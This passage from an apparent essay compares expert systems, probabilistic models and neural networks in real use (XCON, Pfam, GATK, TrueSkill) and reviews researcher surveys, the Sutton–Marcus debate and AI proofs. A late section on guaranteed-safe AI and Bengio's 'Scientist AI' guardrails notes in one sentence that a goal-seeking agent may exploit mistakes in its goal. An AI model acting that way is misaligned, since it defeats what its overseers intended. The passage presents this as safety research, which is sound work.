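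Testing existing language models avoids part of the problem, because they learned from real text. But they may treat meaningless symbols differently from prose, so these tests are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they normally do. The evidence for finite windows has the same weakness. It comes from HMMs with four hidden states and at most eight symbols, and from models with no more than 8 billion parameters. Linear regression can also miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form, so larger models may track hidden states in ways these tests would not detect.

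## Systems in use: from expert systems to probabilistic software

Organisations that use a system for years must pay to run and update it, costs that experiments usually ignore. Their decisions to keep or drop it are therefore useful evidence, although companies choose which successes to publicise.

### XCON and the cost of changing rules

MYCIN never went into routine hospital use, so the best-known test of expert systems came from industry. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold its VAX computers as sets of parts, and customers often ordered parts that would not work together or left out essential ones. Technical editors checked every order by hand, which caused a bottleneck, and DEC had tried several times to automate the work and failed. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University then built a rule-based program called R1, which DEC renamed XCON. It checked each order, added missing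 parts and worked out where each part should go in the cabinets.

DEC received XCON in 1980 with about 750 rules, according to *R1 And Beyond*, an account by Polit, a DEC employee. The engineers who had to maintain it were not AI specialists, and none of them knew the language it was written in. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over, and by then XCON had about 1,000 rules. A few years later it had 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 made in the United States. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) put the total at 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, or roughly 12 every working day. They judged the program's performance satisfactory but found it increasingly difficult to change.

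The rules changed so often because the products did, and each change took a lot of work because the rules affected one another. An invented example is the rule "if a disk drive has no place yet and a cabinet has room, put the drive in that cabinet". Suppose DEC introduces a drive that runs hot and needs a cabinet to itself. Someone has to write a rule for the new drive and also find every old rule that might put something else in its cabinet. When several rules apply at once, the rule language picks one by general preferences, such as favouring the more specific rule, so a new rule can stop an old one from running without anyone editing it. With 750 rules there are about 281,000 pairs that might interact, and with 6,200 there are about 19 million. Most pairs never interact, but the maintainers have to know which ones do.

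DEC responded with RIME, a new rule language designed to make maintenance easier, and rewrote XCON in it. It also set up a training programme consisting of a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

The usual estimate is that XCON saved DEC $25 million a year. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a magazine article from the expert-system boom, gives this figure without a source. Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes, repeats it and adds that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95% to 98% accuracy. The figure probably came from DEC, since nobody else could have calculated it. Much of the other evidence also comes from DEC, whose staff co-wrote the 1987 paper and whose expert-systems team wrote the ten-year retrospective *Expert systems for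 configuration at Digital*.

DEC's figures for the maintenance burden are more believable than its figure for the savings, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its difficulties. Even so, XCON may well have been worth the money. If we guess that each of DEC's 59 maintenance staff cost $100,000 a year, the total for 1989 would have been about $6 million, less than a quarter of the claimed saving.

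AT&T later built a similar program for telephone equipment, also using symbolic AI. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues, 1993) describes this program, PROSE, which stores facts about each product separately from the procedure that uses them. One fact is that two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots on a shelf, so the shelf can hold at most seven of them in total. The software checks that new facts don't contradict existing ones. Preparing factory specifications for one product used to take seven to fourteen days, but PROSE could send a valid order at the push of a button. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, so the facts still needed frequent updates, though PROSE made each update easier.

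A statistical method would have been a poor substitute for either program. When a company launches a new component, it has no past orders to learn from, but its engineers already know exactly how the part fits.

### Published successes and abandoned systems

Publications alone give an overly favorable picture of how other companies fared. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found records of 440 expert systems in use and reported that many had cut tasks from days to hours, minutes or seconds. But it relied on published papers, and people seldom write papers about systems their companies have stopped using.

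Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, did a telephone survey of commercial systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. Most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned by 1992, and about a third were thriving. Gill blamed mainly managerial problems, such as losing the developers or failing to win over users, rather than technical or economic failure. At least in this group, then, the expert-system bust reflects companies' difficulty in maintaining the programs more than whether the programs worked. But managerial and technical problems are connected, because a program is more vulnerable to the loss of its developers if only they understand how its rules interact.

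### Profile HMMs in protein search

Proteins are chains of amino acids. Related proteins usually have similar chains and often do similar jobs, so biologists can guess what a new protein does by finding its family. Pfam, a database run from the European Bioinformatics Institute, represents each family with a profile HMM.

A profile HMM has a "match" state for each position in the family's typical chain, with its own table of amino-acid probabilities. Other states allow for extra or missing amino acids. Suppose (with invented figures) that one position is tryptophan with probability 0.8. Tryptophan makes up about 1% of amino acids overall, so finding it there multiplies the odds that the protein belongs to the family by 80. At another position, glycine has a probability of 0.35 against a general rate of 7%, which multiplies the odds by 5. If a third position is missing, which happens in 1%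 of family members, the odds fall by a factor of 100. Together these multiply the odds by 80 × 5 × 0.01 = 4, so the protein still looks like a member. The profile HMM penalises a change heavily only where the family rarely varies, whereas a general comparison of two chains would penalise the same change equally at every position.

Pfam's curators start with a small alignment of representative members of a protein family, build a hidden Markov model (HMM) from it, and use a program called HMMER to search for more members. They set a separate acceptance threshold for each family. Release 37.0 had 21,979 families, according to *The Pfam protein families database* (Paysan-Lafosse, Andreeva and colleagues, 2024). Of the 81 million proteins in its reference collection, 76.3% matched at least one family, but the matches covered only 48.8% of the amino acids.

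Since 2020 the Pfam team has worked with researchers now at Google DeepMind on Pfam-N, a neural network that finds family members the HMMs miss. The first version assessed borderline HMMER matches and raised coverage by 4.2%. The latest, based on a transformer designed to divide images into regions, raised it by 8.8%. It found families for 22.8 million proteins that had no Pfam match, and more than 10 million of these had no match in any of the 13 databases used to train the network.

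Pfam-N's network learned from labels that the HMMs had produced, and an earlier version learned from the curators' own alignments. *Cutting-edge deep-learning based tools for metagenomic research*, a review, describes that version as a group of networks trained on about a million of the sequences from which Pfam builds its HMMs. Pfam-N therefore extends the HMMs' work and can't show how well a network would do without that work. HMMs also help check the network's output. When curators examined its predictions for 94 proteins known only in fission yeasts, one of their tests was JackHMMER, a repeated HMM search. The predictions led to four human and five baker's-yeast counterparts that earlier work had missed.

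Paysan-Lafosse and colleagues expect neural networks to replace profile HMMs in the coming years as the main way of finding related proteins. Some of them built Pfam-N, which uses neural networks, so they may favour this forecast, but it is also awkward for Pfam, a database made of HMMs. They give a practical reason for waiting: Pfam-N has used three different approaches in three years, and none is an obvious choice to standardise on.

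*ET-Pfam*, from March 2026, still describes Pfam as a database annotated through profile HMMs. It criticises Pfam for training each HMM separately, because the models can't learn patterns that families share, and it reduces errors by combining several networks that start from a protein language model. But separate training makes it easier for curators to add families. Each HMM for the 1,196 families added in release 37.0 needed only its own alignment, while the team had to retrain Pfam-N to include them.

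Structure predictors use HMMs differently, in a supporting role like the one they have in forced alignment for speech. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's shape partly from an alignment of its relatives, because positions that change together during evolution often touch in the folded protein. Its standard version finds those relatives with JackHMMER and another HMM program, HHblits. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, still runs JackHMMER for proteins and a related HMM program for RNA. HMMs are only one way to make the alignment, though. ColabFold, a popular version of AlphaFold 2, uses a faster search program that isn't based on HMMs. Meta's ESMFold (2022) replaces the alignment with a protein language model, which makes it much faster but generally less accurate when a protein has many known relatives.

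Pfam's curators, in turn, use AlphaFold's predicted shapes to see where one unit of a protein ends and the next begins. One HMM had covered 70% of the human protein ELP1 as a single unit, but the predicted shape showed several, so the curators split the model.

### Finding variants in a genome

Sequencing machines read DNA in short pieces, called reads, typically 100 to 250 letters long. A program lines the reads up with a reference genome, and a "variant caller" then distinguishes real differences in the person's DNA from machine errors. People inherit two copies of most of their DNA, so a variant may be on one copy or both.

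The standard calculation uses Bayes' theorem. Suppose the reference has an A at some position, and six reads cover it, four showing A and two showing G. Assume that the machine reads A as G or G as A one time in a hundred, and that one person in a thousand has a G on one copy there. If both copies are A, the probability of these reads is 0.99⁴ × 0.01², or about 0.0001. If one copy is G, each read is equally likely to show either letter, and the probability is 0.5⁶, or about 0.016. The reads are therefore about 163 times as likely if the person has the variant, but because variants are rare, the probability of the variant is only 14%. A seventh read showing G raises it to 89%.

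Such calculations are sensitive to errors in their assumptions. Laboratories copy DNA before reading it, and about 20% of the reads in early data from the 1000 Genomes Project, an international survey of human variation, were duplicates. If the seventh read is a copy of the sixth, it adds no evidence, and the true figure is still 14%. The assumed error rates can also be wrong. In one dataset, letters expected to be wrong 10% of the time were wrong only 1.6% to 5.3% of the time. Insertions and deletions also caused problems, because a missing letter can shift the rest of a read and look like several separate variants.

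The Genome Analysis Toolkit (GATK), which the Broad Institute in Massachusetts first released in 2010, addresses all of these problems. In *Fifteen Years of the Genome Analysis Toolkit as the De Facto Standard*, Blazyte, Le and colleagues (2026) describe how it marks duplicates, corrects the error rates and rebuilds the possible DNA sequences around a suspicious spot. A pair-HMM then calculates the probability of a read given each possible sequence. It moves along the two together, pairing two letters, adding a letter or skipping one at each step, and the forward recursion sums over every way of lining them up. That sum replaces the single fixed alignment that misled earlier programs.

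GATK reportedly had about 100,000 users a month at one point, and its four main papers had more than 36,000 citations by November 2025. Blazyte and colleagues list 29 projects with at least 1,000 participants. They say that 18 used GATK, one used it only for comparison, and five did not disclose their software. The other five did not use GATK, and four of them used genotyping chips, which read only selected positions in the genome.

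These counts overstate how firmly GATK is established. *Lessons from national biobank projects utilizing whole-genome sequencing for population-scale genomics*, from March 2025, says that UK Biobank used GATK extensively, but also lists UK Biobank and the American All of Us programme among the projects for which DRAGEN is well suited. DRAGEN is a faster commercial product from Illumina, the main maker of sequencing machines. The projects wanted a faster tool because GATK takes a long time to process hundreds of thousands of genomes.

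Laboratories can switch from GATK without giving up HMMs. DRAGEN also uses one to compare reads with possible sequences, and Illumina and the Broad Institute have developed a version of GATK that gives results equivalent to DRAGEN's. Another rival, Sentieon, mainly speeds up GATK's own workflow. *Benchmarking accelerated next-generation sequencing analysis pipelines* (2025) found that a version of GATK's caller that runs on graphics chips gave almost exactly the same results as the ordinary one. A laboratory can therefore speed up its analysis without changing the model.

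Google's DeepVariant does change the model. It turns the reads around a position into something like an image, which a convolutional neural network classifies. Blazyte and colleagues report that DeepVariant, DRAGEN and another program, Strelka2, match or beat GATK's caller on some standard reference genomes, depending on the region and the type of variant. One reference set is a little biased towards GATK, because an earlier GATK caller was used to create it. GATK's own accuracy may have stopped improving. In the tests for *Pangenome-aware DeepVariant* (2025), GATK version 4.6 performed about as well as version 3, last released in 2018.

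Networks have a clearer advantage on insertions and deletions, at least in cancer samples. *A benchmarking study of individual somatic variant callers and voting-based ensembles* (2025) compared 18 programs. On single-letter changes, DRAGEN had an average F-measure of 0.890 and GATK's cancer caller 0.879, ahead of the best network, NeuSomatic, at 0.869. These gaps are small compared with the variation across the four datasets, on which the GATK caller scored from 0.825 to 0.933. On insertions and deletions, two networks led with 0.831 and 0.807, against 0.788 for DRAGEN.

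Users have other reasons to stay with GATK. Its "Best Practices", a complete recommended workflow, let researchers compare results from different studies, and researchers who switch callers halfway through a project may mistake differences between programs for differences between people. Blazyte and colleagues also mention a clinical workflow from 2014 that its developers could validate as a single unit. A hospital laboratory that replaces the caller has to repeat the validation. Companies once had to buy a licence, but GATK has been free for everyone since version 4. These are sensible reasons to keep GATK, but they don't show that an HMM is the better model.

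Users of newer long-read machines had less of an established workflow to protect, and they mostly chose software other than GATK. This suggests that habit partly explains GATK's continued use, but its error model was also designed for short reads, and long-read machines make different errors. Specialised callers often beat GATK on long-read data, and the leading ones, including Clair3 and DeepVariant, are neural networks. GATK also works less well outside human DNA, since many of its defaults assume two copies of each chromosome and a good catalogue of known variants.

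### Rating players with TrueSkill

Microsoft developed TrueSkill to match players of similar ability on its Xbox Live service, including newcomers who have hardly played. It describes each player's skill with a bell curve that has an average μ and an uncertainty σ. Its factor graph links skills to performances in a match, and performances to the result. Most of the factors are Gaussian, as in much robot mapping software. The result shows only who did better, so the exact updated belief is not a bell curve, and the program replaces it with the closest one.

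For a two-player match without draws, the update is

winner's μ goes up by (winner's σ² / c) × v

loser's μ goes down by (loser's σ² / c) × v

Here c² is the sum of 2β² and both players' σ², where β measures how much a player's performance varies from match to match. The number v is large for a surprising result, close to zero for an expected one, and about 0.8 when the players have the same μ.

New players start with μ = 25 and σ = 8.3. When two newcomers play, with β = 4.2, c is 13.2, and the winner rises to 29.2 while the loser falls to 20.8. If a newcomer beats a well-known player with μ = 25 and σ = 1, the newcomer gains about 5.4 points and the other player loses less than 0.1. The older Elo system, which chess federations use, doesn't measure uncertainty separately for each player. Leaderboards show μ − 3σ, so new players start near zero and don't appear above established players after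 one lucky win.

Microsoft says that TrueSkill can find a player's level in as few as 3 games when 16 people play individually, 12 when two people play each other, and 91 in matches between teams of eight. These are theoretical minimums. A two-player match has two possible outcomes, so it gives at most one bit of information, shared between the two players. Ranking a player among 50 takes about 5.6 bits, so each player needs at least 11.3 matches, which rounds up to 12. A team match also gives at most one bit, but 16 people share it. In Microsoft's experiments, players needed two to three times as many games as these minimums.

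*TrueSkill 2* (2018), Microsoft's successor to TrueSkill, is also a probabilistic model. It adds information such as a player's experience, number of kills, tendency to quit and skill in other game modes. It predicted 68% of past Halo 5 results correctly, against 52% for the original. Microsoft first used it in Gears of War 4 and has since used it in Halo 5, Gears 5, Halo Infinite and Forza Motorsport. Most of these games came out after deep learning had become dominant, and Microsoft had plenty of data and neural network researchers, so lack of resources doesn't explain the choice.

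TrueSkill probably uses a probabilistic model because it suits the structure of the problem. The designers know that skill persists between matches and affects results, and the system has to judge a newcomer from a handful of games. Each update needs only a short calculation, and the matchmaker can directly use σ, the uncertainty in a player's estimated skill. It favors pairs with a high chance of a draw, and that chance falls if either player's skill is uncertain. A neural network could improve on some of the model's assumptions. TrueSkill takes a team's skill to be the sum of its members' skills, so it can't learn that two players work well together.

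There is little public evidence about whether a neural network would do better in Microsoft's games. *EsportsBench* notes that researchers have moved towards testing rating systems by how well they predict results on the same data. This compares models fairly but is an awkward way to judge a working matchmaker, which tries to arrange matches that are hard to predict. Microsoft also owns TrueSkill, publishes most of the figures about it and decides which games use it, so TrueSkill's long use shows that it is good enough for Microsoft but not that it would win an open comparison.

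## Surveys and public arguments: what researchers expect of each approach

Most researchers who answered a 2025 survey question thought AI would need a large symbolic component to reason as well as people do. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues that building human knowledge into AI systems eventually holds those systems back. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks need symbols. Several safety researchers want explicit probabilistic models, mostly for reasons other than accuracy.

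### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), one of the field's main scientific societies, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. A panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it with some outside help. AAAI (2025) also surveyed its wider community and got 475 responses, about 20% from students, 67% from people in academia and 19% from people in corporate research. Just over half came from North America.

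One question was whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most mental work. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% thought this "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Another question was what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques would be needed to reach human-level reasoning. AAAI reports that 61.8% said 50% or more, including 24.8% who said 75% or more. The other 38.2% said 25% or less.

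The first result doesn't show support for symbolic AI, because a respondent could doubt that current approaches will scale and want a different kind of neural network, or robots that learn by acting. Sutton, for example, doubts that language models are the way forward but doesn't want more symbols either. The question covered all current approaches, although a caption on an AFP news article by Barfield described it as being only about large language models.

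The second result is more relevant to the dispute, but it is unclear what the percentage measures. Suppose a language model with a trillion weights writes a proof and a small symbolic program checks it. Almost none of the computation is symbolic, yet only the symbolic part guarantees that the proof is correct. One respondent might call this system 1% symbolic and another 50%.

Other answers suggest that many respondents had a loose idea of symbolic methods. Only 23.7% thought a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and 37.4% thought it must guarantee correct results. So at least 38% of those who answered wanted half or more of the techniques to be symbolic but did not consider a formal solver essential to reasoning. Respondents agreed most clearly on the importance of integrating learning and reasoning, which 76.9% rated 6 or 7 out of 7.

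### Who answers

Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the ones on reasoning, and 79% of those said that reasoning was relevant to their own research. The 61.8% therefore represents about 34% of all 475 respondents. That would be the true share if everyone who skipped the topic would have chosen 25% or less. If they would all have chosen 50% or more, the true share would be 79%.

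Other topics drew fewer people. The chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality* drew 36% of respondents. The questions on AI with a physical body drew 31%, and AAAI warns that this self-selected group may be biased. If the AGI questions drew between 31% and 55%, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people.

The three chairs of the reasoning chapter, Christian Bessiere, Holger Hoos and Subbarao Kambhampati, also had a stake, since they are known for work on constraint solving, logic solvers and planning. They took the low support for formal solvers as a sign that researchers should do more to explain the success of formal reasoning.

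Larger surveys also have low response rates. In mid-2024, O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, and they report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5.3% finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, or 4.3% of the people invited. The team deliberately didn't ask for predictions, because they think treating researchers as forecasters hides how uncertain and divided researchers are. When asked what worried them most, only 3% of respondents named a threat to human existence.

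The critics' main target was the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, run by the research group AI Impacts since 2016. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that differently framed questions produce substantially different results. In the 2023 survey, the median researcher gave even odds that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

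Survey results also depend on who is recruited. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), which describes a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, mentions an earlier poll of 21 people at a 2009 AGI conference. A group polled in 2011, which included some of the same people, was more cautious.

The newest surveys cover dates and policy, so they reveal little about which approach researchers expect to win. The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same panel repeatedly, which makes changes of opinion easier to trust. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey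 in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems.

### Sutton and the use of computation

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton claims that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that building in human knowledge brings a quick improvement, but computation keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it eventually overtake those built on human knowledge. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. BBN's experiment, in which adding expert pronunciation rules made its speech recogniser less accurate, fits the pattern.

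Sutton's essay groups AI methods by whether they can use unlimited computation, and names two that can, search and learning. Search is a central technique of symbolic AI. Avigad credits Deep Blue's chess victory to symbolic AI, whereas Sutton treats it as a victory for massive search over programs built on human understanding of chess. Sutton also counts hidden Markov models among the winners in speech recognition, because they replaced hand-written knowledge with statistics and more computation. By this reasoning, a probabilistic model is at a disadvantage only if its structure stops it from improving with more data and computing power.

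Sutton doesn't think language models fully follow the lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they learn to imitate what people write and have no goal in the world. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

Astral Codex Ten's blog post *New Paradigms Won't Save You* gives a different reason for betting on scale. It argues that if language models stop improving, the leading companies will try the alternatives they already have until one works, and progress will continue. Someone who agrees with the 76% could therefore still forecast progress by extending the current trend. This assumes that a good enough alternative exists and that companies can find it quickly. Researchers took about two decades to learn how to train neural networks with more than one layer, though far fewer people were working on the problem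 then.

### Marcus and the need for symbols

Marcus's case began with a small experiment, which *The Algebraic Mind* (2001) develops into a general argument. A simple network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers, but it sees only even ones, which end in 0. When it is then given 1111, it tends to output 1110, whereas a person would answer 1111.

The failure comes from the learning rule, which changes each weight in proportion to the error and to the weight's input. The last input digit is 0 in every training example, so the weight that connects it to the last output never changes, and that output learns only to be 0. A programmer would write "output = x", which works for any x, including values absent from the training examples. Marcus concluded that intelligence needs this kind of operation on variables.

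Later networks avoid this failure by using the same weights at every position, so what they learn about the first digit also applies to the last. Marcus has kept to the broader claim. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) proposes hybrid systems that combine learning with symbolic operations, stored knowledge and explicit models of the world. Because Marcus accepts the need for learning, a network that learns well is evidence against him only if it also reasons reliably in unfamiliar situations without symbolic parts.

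According to *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, Marcus argued his case on Twitter for most of 2019, and the argument ended that December in a civil debate with Yoshua Bengio. Both saw a need for the two sides to work together. One exchange concerned an OpenAI robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. A neural network moved the fingers, while a conventional algorithm, Kociemba's, worked out which faces to turn. Marcus pointed out that the network hadn't solved the puzzle. Others replied that it could have learned to with more training.

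Some researchers think the argument is largely out of date because working systems already combine symbolic and neural methods. In *The Third AI Summer*, a lecture published in 2022, Henry Kautz sorts these combinations by which part calls the other. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, is a symbolic search that calls a neural network to judge positions. In another type, the neural network calls a symbolic program, as a language model does when it uses a calculator. AAAI's panel, of which Kautz was a member, describes calculators and databases as tools that language models use to check facts.

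### Neural probabilistic logic programming

Researchers call deliberate combinations of this kind neurosymbolic AI, and one branch also includes probability. *DeepGraphLog for Layered Neurosymbolic AI* (Kikaj, Marra and colleagues, 2025) explains this branch with a program about toy blocks, written in the language ProbLog. The program's three uncertain facts are that block a is on block b with probability 0.7, next to block c with probability 0.4, and light with probability 0.5. Its rules are certain. A block can move if it is on or next to another, and the move is legal if the block is also light.

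ProbLog treats the facts as independent and adds up the probabilities of every combination in which the move is legal:

- on b, next to c, light: 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14
- on b, not next to c, light: 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21
- not on b, next to c, light: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06

The total is 0.41. In DeepProbLog, an extension of ProbLog, a neural network computes the probabilities from a picture of the blocks. Suppose the only training label is that the move was legal. Raising 0.7 to 0.8 would raise the total to 0.44, so backpropagation through the sum pushes the network towards "on b". The network can learn what "on" looks like without anyone labelling it in a picture. Training through a conditional random field or a robot's least-squares solver passes errors back to the network in a similar way.

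The independence assumption also causes errors here. Suppose a camera shows that the block is either on b or next to c, but not both, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. If the block can move from either position, the probability that it can move is 1. A program that lists the positions as independent facts gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.76. The programmer can add the missing dependency by hand, but only if they know about it, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts.

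Kikaj and colleagues use a graph neural network, which works on objects and the links between them, to learn such connections. The network takes the facts that hold in each combination and outputs the probability that the block can move. Networks and rules can then alternate in any order, whereas DeepProbLog always applies the network first. But a learned connection is harder to read than the rule it replaces, so a user who chose logic because it is easy to inspect loses some of that advantage.

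### A proof that a program can check

All sides accept that in September 2026 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

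A proof checker such as Lean is a symbolic program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. For example, a proof that the sum of two even numbers, 2m and 2n, is even has to give a whole number k for which 2m + 2n = 2k. If a neural network proposes k = m × n, Lean rejects it. If the network proposes k = m + n, Lean confirms the equation by algebra and accepts the proof. The network's guesses can be unreliable because a wrong one only wastes computing time.

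The two camps had already published their interpretations of this kind of system. After AlphaProof's success at the 2024 Olympiad, Marcus and Ernest Davis cited it as evidence that the future of AI is neurosymbolic, since its neural part proposed steps and Lean checked them. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Sutton emphasize that AlphaProof learned by starting from about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generating a hundred million more through interaction with the formal system. On their account, Lean resembles the rules of chess, which determine whether a player has won but contain no advice on how to play.

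The Navier–Stokes proof fits both readings, because learning with a huge amount of computation found it and symbolic software made it trustworthy. The readings differ on whether a network needs the checker to find proofs or only to confirm them. The Olympiad results of 2025 favour Sutton's side, since the language models did even better without a checker. Comparing the same model with and without Lean on much longer proofs would be a better test, because one undetected error early in a long proof can invalidate everything after it.

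How much the network discovered is also in dispute. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen the work.

Avigad, a logician, wrote in early 2025 that researchers still disagreed about how much AI needs systems like Lean to become good at mathematics, though many thought combining such systems with neural networks was the most promising approach. He also argued that people need explicit mathematics to state what they want from an AI system and to check what it gives them. That argument holds even if neural networks can find every proof unaided.

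### Probabilistic models as a safety measure

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that AI systems should come with quantitative safety guarantees. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. If the world model is probabilistic, the guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

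In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues make a related proposal for a "Scientist AI" with no goals of its own. It would generate theories that explain the data, assign each a probability, and answer questions by averaging over them. Suppose an action has a 0.1% chance of causing harm under one theory, which has a probability of 0.9, and a 30% chance under another, which has a probability of 0.1. A system that used only the more probable theory would estimate the risk at 0.1% and go ahead. Averaging gives 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0309, or about 3%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the action.

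The argument for explicit probabilities is that the prior, the theories and the data determine a correct answer. Bengio and colleagues expect more computation to bring the system closer to that answer, whereas a more powerful goal-seeking agent may get better at exploiting mistakes in its goal.

Critics reply that such models may never cover the situations that matter. The number of theories doubles with every causal link that might be present or absent, so Bengio and colleagues use neural networks to approximate the average over them. It is then hard to tell how far the approximation is from the true answer, as it is with the encoder in a variational autoencoder. More computation can reduce the error, but it doesn't show how much remains.

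Andrew Dickson raises another objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof applies to the world model, and nobody has a model of the human body, let alone of a society, accurate enough to support strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with narrower settings and using AI to help build the models. AI's recent success with formal proofs makes the verifier look more practical than it did in 2024. It helps much less with the world model, because a checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from a description of a virus but not that the description is accurate.

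### How earlier expectations turned out

The founders of symbolic AI expected too much too soon. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, quotes Simon and Newell predicting in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The site lists only failed and unsettled predictions, so it can't show how often AI researchers have been right.

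Recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI, at least in mathematics. According to Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, expected AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium problem, in about 2054. AI did so less than two years after the survey. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, gave a median chance of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 30% or lower. Todd also recalls that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted the breakthrough in July 2025, and that Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd's own estimate was a 7% chance by the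 end of 2027.

Forecasts over shorter periods have been more accurate than Todd's examples, though AI progressed faster than some of them predicted. In spring 2026, the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success by the end of the year. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for 2025 were close to the results on most benchmarks, and clearly too low only on Cybench, a test of hacking skill.

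No fixed adjustment can correct these errors, since some expert forecasts have been decades too early and others decades too late. The 76% who doubted that current approaches would scale to AGI may still be right, because solving mathematical problems isn't general intelligence. But the survey predates most of the recent results in mathematics, where researchers had badly underestimated what those approaches could do.

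Opinions are also a poor guide to what researchers work on. In 2025, the year that AAAI published its members' doubts, about 19% of the conference papers that Khanbayov and Kurban counted had a keyword containing "language model". Avigad looked through the AI pages on the website of Carnegie Mellon, Newell and Simon's university, and could not find the word "logic". Researchers who expect to need symbols eventually can still have good reasons to work on networks now, since networks have the money and the computers and give the quickest results.
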